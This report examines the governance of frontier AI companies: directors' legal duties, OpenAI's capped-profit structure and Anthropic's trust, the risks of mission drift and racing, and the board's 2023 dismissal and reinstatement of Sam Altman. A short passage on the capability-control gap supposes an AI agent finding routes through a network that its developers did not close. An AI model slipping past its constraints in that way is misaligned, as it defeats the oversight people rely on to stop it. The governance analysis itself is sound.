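# The risks a frontier AI company's board is expected to raise: governance failure, mission drift, and control that lags behind capability

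## What is the board of a frontier AI company for, and which risks is it expected to raise?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both frontier developers with an unusual legal form. Their founders considered the technology dangerous as well as useful and thought profit alone was a poor guide to developing it, so they wrote a public mission into the companies' founding documents and gave some directors or trustees the power to put that mission ahead of shareholders' profit. Lawyers, researchers and former employees have since examined how well such arrangements work, and they repeatedly raise the same risks: that commercial pressure changes the mission, that AI systems become more capable faster than anyone learns to control them, and that competition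 determines how fast the companies work.

The board of directors is responsible for noticing such things and acting on them. Both firms are covered by the company law of the US state of Delaware, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places the business of every corporation under the direction of its board. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors hire and fire senior executives, set and oversee long-term strategy, and approve major transactions, some of which also need a shareholder vote. They do not run the company from day to day. They rely on what managers tell them, and are legally expected to read it critically. The chief executive acts as the board's delegate, as Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson restated in early 2024 in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*.

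Here, raising a risk means identifying it, telling the people who can act on it, and putting it on record. Directors have some legal duty to make sure that warnings about central risks reach them, but which risks seem central depends on who the directors are. In an ordinary start-up, many directors represent investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, ask for board seats to protect their risky investments. These directors have good reason to raise dangers to the company's value. Whether they must also raise dangers to people outside the company depends on whom they legally serve.

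### Whom directors serve

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation rather than for themselves, and forbids them to break the law for profit. Within those limits, the business judgment rule gives them wide discretion. A court will not second-guess a decision they made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

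However, directors may weigh the interests of other groups only as far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. A director who wants to hold back a profitable model because it might harm strangers therefore needs a business reason, such as the risk of lawsuits or lost customers. Such reasons are not hard to find. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, cites scholars who think the business judgment rule already gives ordinary directors most of the protection they need to consider outsiders.

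A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so its directors owe the same duties of care and loyalty to its charitable purpose instead. In 2015, OpenAI's founders undertook to develop AI "for the public benefit" and not for "the private gain of any person", according to the founding terms quoted by ProMarket. Enforcement is weak because typically only fellow directors and the state's attorney general can sue over a breach.

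A purpose as broad as the good of humanity is also open to dispute. Lawyers at the firm Foley & Lardner doubted that the law would let OpenAI's directors serve "all of humanity" to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) instead treats OpenAI as a set of entities that exist to advance a charity's purposes. This reading fits the documents better, because OpenAI's investors and employees had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns.

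A public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, falls between the two forms. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. The statute does not rank the three, and directors owe no duty under it to the members of the public who stand to benefit. A director satisfies the law if the decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

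Only shareholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over the balance. Fan and Nguyen put OpenAI's valuation in October 2024 at $157 billion. In a PBC worth that much, 2 per cent would be about $3.1 billion. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. This could soon matter at Anthropic, which is preparing a public listing, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has authority over AI development.

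A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). A private PBC that needed capital had borrowed from two existing investors, whose holding would rise from about 25 per cent of the company to nearly 85 per cent once they converted the debt into shares. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value for stockholders, but the judge held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even in such a sale. He dismissed the claims because the stockholders had not shown that the committee was uninformed or conflicted. Applied to an AI company, the ruling gives the board much the same protection whether it turns down revenue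 for the sake of safety or accepts it.

This latitude explains why some people regarded the PBC as a step down for OpenAI. In Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general, legal experts and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's plan to restructure. A follow-up to the letter pointed out that directors of the proposed PBC would have no duty to advance the charitable mission above all else unless the new company's charter imposed one, whereas the existing company's operating agreement already did.

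### OpenAI's path from charity to capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research venture. Its backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, intended to put in $1 billion over time and to share the research, code and patents for free. Fan and Nguyen quote Altman's reason for choosing a nonprofit: "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders." He also admitted he had very little experience with nonprofits. At first, he and Musk were the only directors.

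OpenAI needed more money than it had. Musk left the board in February 2018 and stopped funding the organisation, just as its leaders were realising how much computing power advanced models would need. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars and that no existing legal structure suited it. It set up a new company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company and kept that structure until 2025.

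On paper, the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI's for-profit entity. The for-profit had no board of its own, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* notes. The nonprofit managed it through a separate, wholly owned entity, so the nonprofit's directors governed both organizations. Only a minority of those directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors. The paperwork for investors and employees opened with large purple boxes stating that the mission came before profit.

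The founders wanted a cap because they thought they might achieve their goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If they succeeded, they expected AGI to create orders of magnitude more value than they would owe to investors and staff, and uncapped shares would have given all of that value to a small group of people. With a cap, OpenAI could still raise capital and offer the equity that start-up employees expect.

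OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times the sum invested, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, a person who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after that stake had generated $1 billion. If the stake generated $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing. If it generated $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion.

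Below the cap, every extra dollar goes to the investor, who therefore has an ordinary shareholder's reasons to want revenue soon. The cap can change what an investor wants only when a return above it looks likely enough to matter, which it rarely does in the early years of a research company. OpenAI defended the multiple as "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and the arithmetic partly supports this. An investor who expects either to lose everything or to collect the full 100 times their investment breaks even if the chance of success is 1 per cent.

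*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses Microsoft as an example, which had by then invested $13 billion. A cap of 100 times that investment would be $1.3 trillion, so OpenAI would have to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap limited Microsoft's returns. That figure is best read as an upper bound. Fortune (2019) reported that the 100-times cap applied to the first round of backers, which did not include Microsoft, and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI expected those later multiples to be lower. Even with a hypothetical cap of 20 times its investment, Microsoft could have received up to $260 billion.

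The cap may not have been fixed, either. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared. Compounded, that rate would double the multiple in about four years.

The cap served the purpose the founders gave for it, which was to settle who would get the money if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. It did very little to control how OpenAI would behave before then, and the design relied on the nonprofit's board for that.

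Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is a PBC whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has never capped its investors' returns. Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

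### Three risks

**Mission drift** is a gradual move of a company's actual priorities away from its stated purpose. It can happen without anyone deciding on it. A company can keep its mission statement word for word while its budgets, hiring and release dates come to follow revenue. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of market pressure to push socially minded companies towards pure profit. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies in December 2023, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* credits him as the first to do so. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a summary by Aprill and her co-authors of their article, describes the danger for a charity that owns a business as the for-profit entities subordinating the nonprofit's purpose to their own interest in profit. A board is well placed to see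 this risk because it approves the strategy and the large deals. But each deal may look reasonable when it comes up for approval, even if together the deals move the company away from its purpose.

**The capability-control gap** is the distance between what an AI system can do and what its developer can reliably monitor, constrain or stop. Some writers call it "competence versus control". Control does not necessarily grow with capability. For example, an AI agent that can carry out long tasks across a computer network may also be able to find routes through it that its developers did not think to close. OpenAI's 2019 announcement already listed as risks machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified wrongly and people subverting systems after release.

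Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical from institutional control, which is useful for thinking about boards. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. A working off switch doesn't help if the person entitled to use it learns of the problem a month late, and a well-informed board can order a halt that its engineers are unable to carry out.

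**A pace of development set by rivals** is a risk that no single company creates. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so all of them, acting in good faith, move faster than any of them thinks wise. A company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. OpenAI's founders foresaw this risk and said they were willing to merge with another organisation that shared their values, even at the cost of payouts to investors, to avoid a race in which safety would be hard to prioritise. According to Fan and Nguyen, the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 started such a race. The product drew more than 100 million users in two months, and venture firms and large technology companies rushed to finance its competitors.

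The three risks make one another worse. Keeping up with rivals takes capital, and investors usually want a return, which encourages mission drift. Moving quickly also leaves less time to check each system before the next one arrives, so control falls further behind capability. If a board raises only one of these risks, it may therefore be overlooking another that is causing it.

### What the analyses have in common

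The table sets out which risks eight analyses name.

| Analysis | Risks it names | Its main point |
|---|---|---|
| *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* | Mission drift; the control gap in passing | Founders guarded against shareholders, yet employees and suppliers with equity can push a company towards profit even harder |
| Fan and Nguyen | Mission drift; pace set by rivals | Reliance on large technology companies endangers safety, so the law should require a board committee on AI safety |
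| Tallarita, as the Harvard Law Review chapter cites him | Mission drift; catastrophic harm | Good corporate governance can help for a transitional phase, but government must take on AI safety |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Capability-control gap; pace set by rivals | Companies, capital and countries have arranged matters so that nobody is in a position to say no |
| CLS Blue Sky Blog | Mission drift, as "mission confusion"; poor monitoring of AI risk | Nonprofit directors need discipline to serve a vague mission when the business they own outweighs it |
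| Foley & Lardner | Mission drift; dependence on the chief executive | Legal control of a company is not the same as actual power over it |
| Aprill and colleagues | Mission drift | Some government authority must stay alert, or profit may override the charity's purpose |
| Not for Private Gain | Mission drift | A PBC's directors would not have to put the charitable mission first |

Seven of the eight analyses, written mostly by lawyers, name mission drift. Company law has long dealt with loyalty and purpose but has much less to offer on the behaviour of software or competitors, so the literature's emphasis is a poor guide to how large the three risks are. A board that relied only on these analyses to identify risks would watch its investors closely and might never ask how its engineers would stop a model.

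Dependence on one chief executive is another risk that comes up repeatedly. Foley & Lardner's lawyers credit Altman with a key part in raising $13 billion and in securing computing power from Microsoft. When funding, computing power and staff loyalty all depend on one person, directors will find it hard to act on a warning about that person, even if they have the legal power to do so. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

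Several writers worry about directors and executives with conflicting roles. Until 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested outside money, some of it Microsoft's, in young AI companies. Fan and Nguyen cite press reports that he had no financial interest in the fund, but they still see a risk that its investors would press for rapid deployment over caution. Overlapping boards are harder to avoid when a charity owns a business.

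Foundations in Europe have long controlled companies, including Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Carlsberg (Eldar and Orberg, 2025, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*). Research cited in the Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the managers from being captured by the profit motive. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a fully independent board. Critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* object that the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has essentially the same board as the company it oversees.

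Another risk is that the company's guardians answer to nobody. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee. Anthropic's trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to say who may enforce it. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious for a body that exists to check the profit motive. Stockholders might well sue trustees who damage the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let it pursue an unsafe but profitable strategy.

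## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and why did the board act?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats. The order of events is well established, but the directors' reasons are less clear because they explained very little at the time, and most of what they have said since comes from interviews or testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

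### The board before the vote

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members that November. Altman sat on it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The three independent directors, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who directed strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

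The investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, all left the board during 2023, reducing it from nine members to six. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the independent directors had four votes between them, which was enough on a board of six but would have been one short on a board of nine.

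Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited because it did not seem feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Part of his testimony is online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

### From dismissal to return

The directors told Altman of their decision in a video call at around noon in California, minutes before it took effect. Microsoft, despite its large investment in OpenAI, had little warning either. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that "a deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI said this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples.

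The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Over the weekend, the press reported that several investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, were trying to bring Altman back. Thrive was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees who hoped to sell shares therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, in addition to any loyalty they felt. The Verge reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but then missed a deadline to do so.

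Sutskever described a conversation in the days after the dismissal in which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no.

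The other conversation was about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, during which he was unhappy with the idea and the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati and other executives pressed for a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft (Fortune, 2023).

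Testifying in 2026, Nadella acknowledged that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Microsoft wanted to stabilise OpenAI, asked the board for clarity and made contingency plans to hire the staff. The American Bazaar quoted Nadella as saying that the directors never explained the dismissal and calling the affair "sort of an amateur city".

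On Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in an open letter to leave unless the board resigned. Fortune reported 700 signatories. The most complete press count is 745 of 770 employees, or about 97 per cent, probably because more staff signed after the early reports. Sutskever signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

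The directors agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman, and he was back by Wednesday. Shear called the outcome "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. In messages to staff, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor welcomed a non-voting observer from Microsoft.

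Altman had set conditions for coming back. He testified that he wanted the old board replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Jurors at the same trial saw texts in which he and Nadella discussed new board members, Courthouse News reported.

### The first explanations

The board accused Altman of insufficient candour without saying what about, which left reporters to guess. An internal memo that Axios obtained ruled out "malfeasance". Shear, who had promised an investigation when he took the job, denied that disagreements had led to the dismissal.

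The press offered several other theories. The technology journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath described a conflict over Altman's pursuit of profit, which peaked at a developer conference earlier that month, where he announced customised versions of ChatGPT. Other reports pointed to Q*, a secretive research project on mathematical reasoning. Its results had supposedly alarmed some staff, who told the board shortly before the vote. In December, the Washington Post reported that complaints of abusive behaviour by Altman had been a major factor in the board's decision.

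These reports relied heavily on anonymous sources, and they can't all have identified the main cause. The Q* theory has held up least well. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave other reasons when they later testified about the dismissal.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board gave the investigation to a special committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers. On 8 December 2023, the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

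WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because of "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between him and the directors. It found that the decision did not stem from concerns about "product safety or security", "the pace of development", the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers or business partners. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

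The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means that the board could lawfully have kept him, and the finding about the board's discretion means that it could also lawfully dismiss him. Neither is a finding that he had been candid. WilmerHale also concluded that the November announcement accurately recounted the board's reasons, so the directors did believe that he had been insufficiently candid and were not using the accusation to cover another motive. The published summary does not include a finding on whether that belief was correct.

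WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had acted. It found that they had moved on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in their announcement. The directors had expected their decision to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. In his deposition, Sutskever agreed with the criticism, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience.

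The later board took the review as support for Altman. It expressed full confidence in him and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. Taylor told reporters of "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). He added that the earlier directors had acted in good faith.

It isn't clear what WilmerHale put in writing. OODA Loop reported in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI chose not to publish. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman found that no written report had come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman told the magazine that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this. OpenAI's own summary mentions several briefings of the special committee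 but no written report.

Without one, outsiders cannot tell which incidents the lawyers examined or what they concluded about each. The committee's independence is also open to question, since Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. But Sutskever, who had pushed for the dismissal, said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. WilmerHale had interviewed him, but he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

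### Toner's account

In May 2024, Toner became the first of the departed directors to publicly explain the decision in detail. She said Altman had withheld information from the board about matters including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. According to Toner, two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman to the board and supplied screenshots and other documents as evidence of lying and manipulation.

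Later testimony gave some support to the complaint about ChatGPT. Zilis, who was a director when the product came out, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI was releasing it "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and is the mother of four of his children.

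The complaint about the fund was partly that Altman had not told the board he owned it. He reportedly had no financial interest in the fund, but that does not settle whether he should have disclosed his ownership. At trial in 2026, Altman said more generally that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

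### Sutskever's memo

Besides their own experience, the three independent directors had a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent them in the autumn of 2023. He began it with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", and also accused Altman of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever recalled that one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to prepare the memo after he had made the same complaints in conversation. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

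He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". That helps explain why the board never asked Altman for his side. It also meant that nobody with a different view of the incidents saw the accusations before the vote.

The New Yorker obtained a larger collection of about 70 pages, which Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request from internal messages, documents and photographs. Some of it concerned how Altman had described safety matters to executives and directors. Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman, which may explain the difference in length. The magazine also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*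 (2026). The reporters described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, including, he testified, most or all of the screenshots. In his memo, he wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also named people who could confirm various incidents and suggested that the directors speak to some of them. He testified that it "didn't occur to" him to speak to these people himself, and he did not know whether the directors had.

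One accusation in the memo bears directly on safety. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. The memo alleged that Altman had misrepresented to Murati the view of Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, on whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed this review. Murati later gave the same account under oath, according to *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), from the trade news site Shopifreaks. She said Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need a review, but when she asked Kwon, she found that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing".

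That is first-hand evidence of conflicting statements about a safety procedure, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Musk's lawyer made that claim at trial, but Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the process, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had not changed his mind about the episode but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

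### What the witnesses said in 2026

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its charitable origins, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The case produced the fullest set of sworn accounts of Altman's dismissal. Toner testified by video that the decision began with Sutskever confiding his concerns. Ortutay and O'Brien quote her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour by Altman, which "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

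McCauley's testimony closely matched this. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She explained that OpenAI's structure, meant to resist investors' pressure, only worked if its leaders kept the board informed. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she said the directors were not confident that they could make informed decisions, and she expected the stakes to rise as the technology advanced.

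Murati supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but she had evidently not concluded from it that he should go, or at least not in the way the board removed him. She accused him of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said that he had deceived her at times and undermined her in her job. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. After the dismissal, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

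Under cross-examination, Altman said he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He would not accept that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Most of these witnesses had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever had both founded AI companies. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and had their own decision to defend. Altman was fighting to keep his position, since Musk had asked the court to remove him. Sutskever had conflicting interests, because he also still held a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His testimony nonetheless confirmed the accusations he had made against Altman and showed how little he had done to check them. Both admissions are more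 credible because they were awkward to make.

David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean who testified as an expert witness for Musk, took a stricter view than WilmerHale. He said a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume that both had happened, so his opinion is only about what a board should do if they had.

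### Which explanations the evidence supports

Loss of trust is by far the best-supported explanation. The board gave it as the reason on the day it fired Altman, WilmerHale confirmed it, and three of the four directors who voted later testified to it. Altman agrees that trust broke down, and the remaining dispute is over whose fault that was. The evidence on that question is considerable but uneven. Several former colleagues have testified that Altman had a habit of telling different people different things, but the memo the directors had was largely second-hand.

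No public evidence shows that a dangerous model or a particular research result prompted the dismissal, and WilmerHale's finding on product safety counts against that explanation. But safety was part of why trust mattered. Toner complained of inaccurate information about safety processes, and Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo concerns the same problem. A director can lose confidence in what she is told about safety reviews without believing that any product is unsafe. On this reading, WilmerHale's finding and the directors' accounts are compatible, though the summary is too short to show whether this reading was intended.

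The evidence that a dispute over commercial direction led to Altman's dismissal is weaker. It comes mainly from press reports from November 2023, and WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development as a cause. Zilis's evidence about ChatGPT comes closest to supporting this explanation, but she described the board's complaint as being about not hearing of a major release. The directors may well have disliked the company's commercial turn, but it remains unproven that they dismissed Altman because of it.

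Personal conflict clearly played some part. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, according to press reports, and Murati felt he undermined hers. There was also friction with Toner, who published an article that month that, as Sutskever recalled, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it.

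These quarrels help explain who came forward that autumn, but Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal since at least the previous year, well before he lost any responsibilities. The dismissal also needed the votes of all four directors, and the quarrels don't explain why McCauley and D'Angelo supported it, since none of the reported ones involved either of them.

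## What does the 2023 episode show about the power of a board?

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. No investor could outvote them, no court stepped in, and the law firm that later reviewed the decision found it within their discretion. Even so, he was chief executive again within five days. A board can take away an executive's job and authority, but it doesn't control his colleagues' loyalty, its partners' computers or its investors' money, all of which OpenAI depended on.

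### How the directors lost

The employees' threat to leave did the most damage to the board's position. A researcher who resigns alone in protest loses a job and barely hurts the company, but if nearly everyone leaves at once, the team survives elsewhere and the company loses most of the people who do its work. The staff needed somewhere to go, and Microsoft provided it. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could take in Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, The American Bazaar reported from Nadella's testimony. Nadella also wanted to stop the two men from founding a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News.

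Many employees had money at stake in the share sale that the dismissal had put in doubt. In 2026 testimony, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), and Sutskever put his at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. Those figures overstate what anyone stood to lose in 2023, because OpenAI's valuation had since risen about tenfold. Employees who moved to Microsoft would also have missed the sale, unless Microsoft made up the difference. Most employees were probably better off with Altman back at OpenAI, and threatening to leave was a way to bring that about.

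Microsoft also had leverage. It held 49 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company, and the Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* pointed out that Microsoft's investment came in instalments and mostly as credits for cloud computing. Microsoft publicly reaffirmed the partnership on the day of the dismissal, but the directors would have known that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers.

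The directors also left others to explain what had happened. McCauley testified that they heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice. On Sunday, the directors wrote in a memo to staff that the dismissal was "the only path to advance and defend the mission", but they did not say what Altman had done. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), quote the memo in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

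As a last resort, the directors could have let OpenAI fail. Toner had argued that this might be consistent with the mission, but it made sense only if the work slowed or stopped as a result. She later testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us", according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. If the staff could continue the same research at Microsoft, closing OpenAI would do little except end the nonprofit's control over that research.

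Merging with Anthropic would have given the directors new leaders and a second team of researchers. Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to The Information's Rocket Drew. Once the merger talks failed, the directors had nobody to replace the people who were threatening to leave.

Their legal position still gave the directors some bargaining power. Nobody could remove them, so Altman needed their agreement to return, and they secured conditions in exchange, including the investigation into his conduct.

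### Do capital and staff hold the real power?

On one reading of these events, the people who supply the money and the work hold the power, regardless of the charter. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023), published within weeks of the crisis, drew five lessons from it. First, a company that is serious about a social purpose must constrain its executives as well as its investors. Second, even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Third, independence alone won't make directors pursue a social goal, so they also need incentives or outside scrutiny of their decisions. Fourth, the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable. Fifth, AI companies should choose directors with "cognitive distance", who see the technology's risks differently from the people building it. According to Board Agenda, Tallarita thought the old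 board might have had too little of this distance because it included so many AI experts, and that the businesspeople on the new board might too.

In a Jotwell review of the article, the legal scholar Matteo Gatti explained how a charter can fail without anyone breaking it. By hiring Altman and his team, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The charter did not stop employees from taking their skills to a company without one. A stricter charter might not help, because investors would rather fund a rival that left them more hope of profit.

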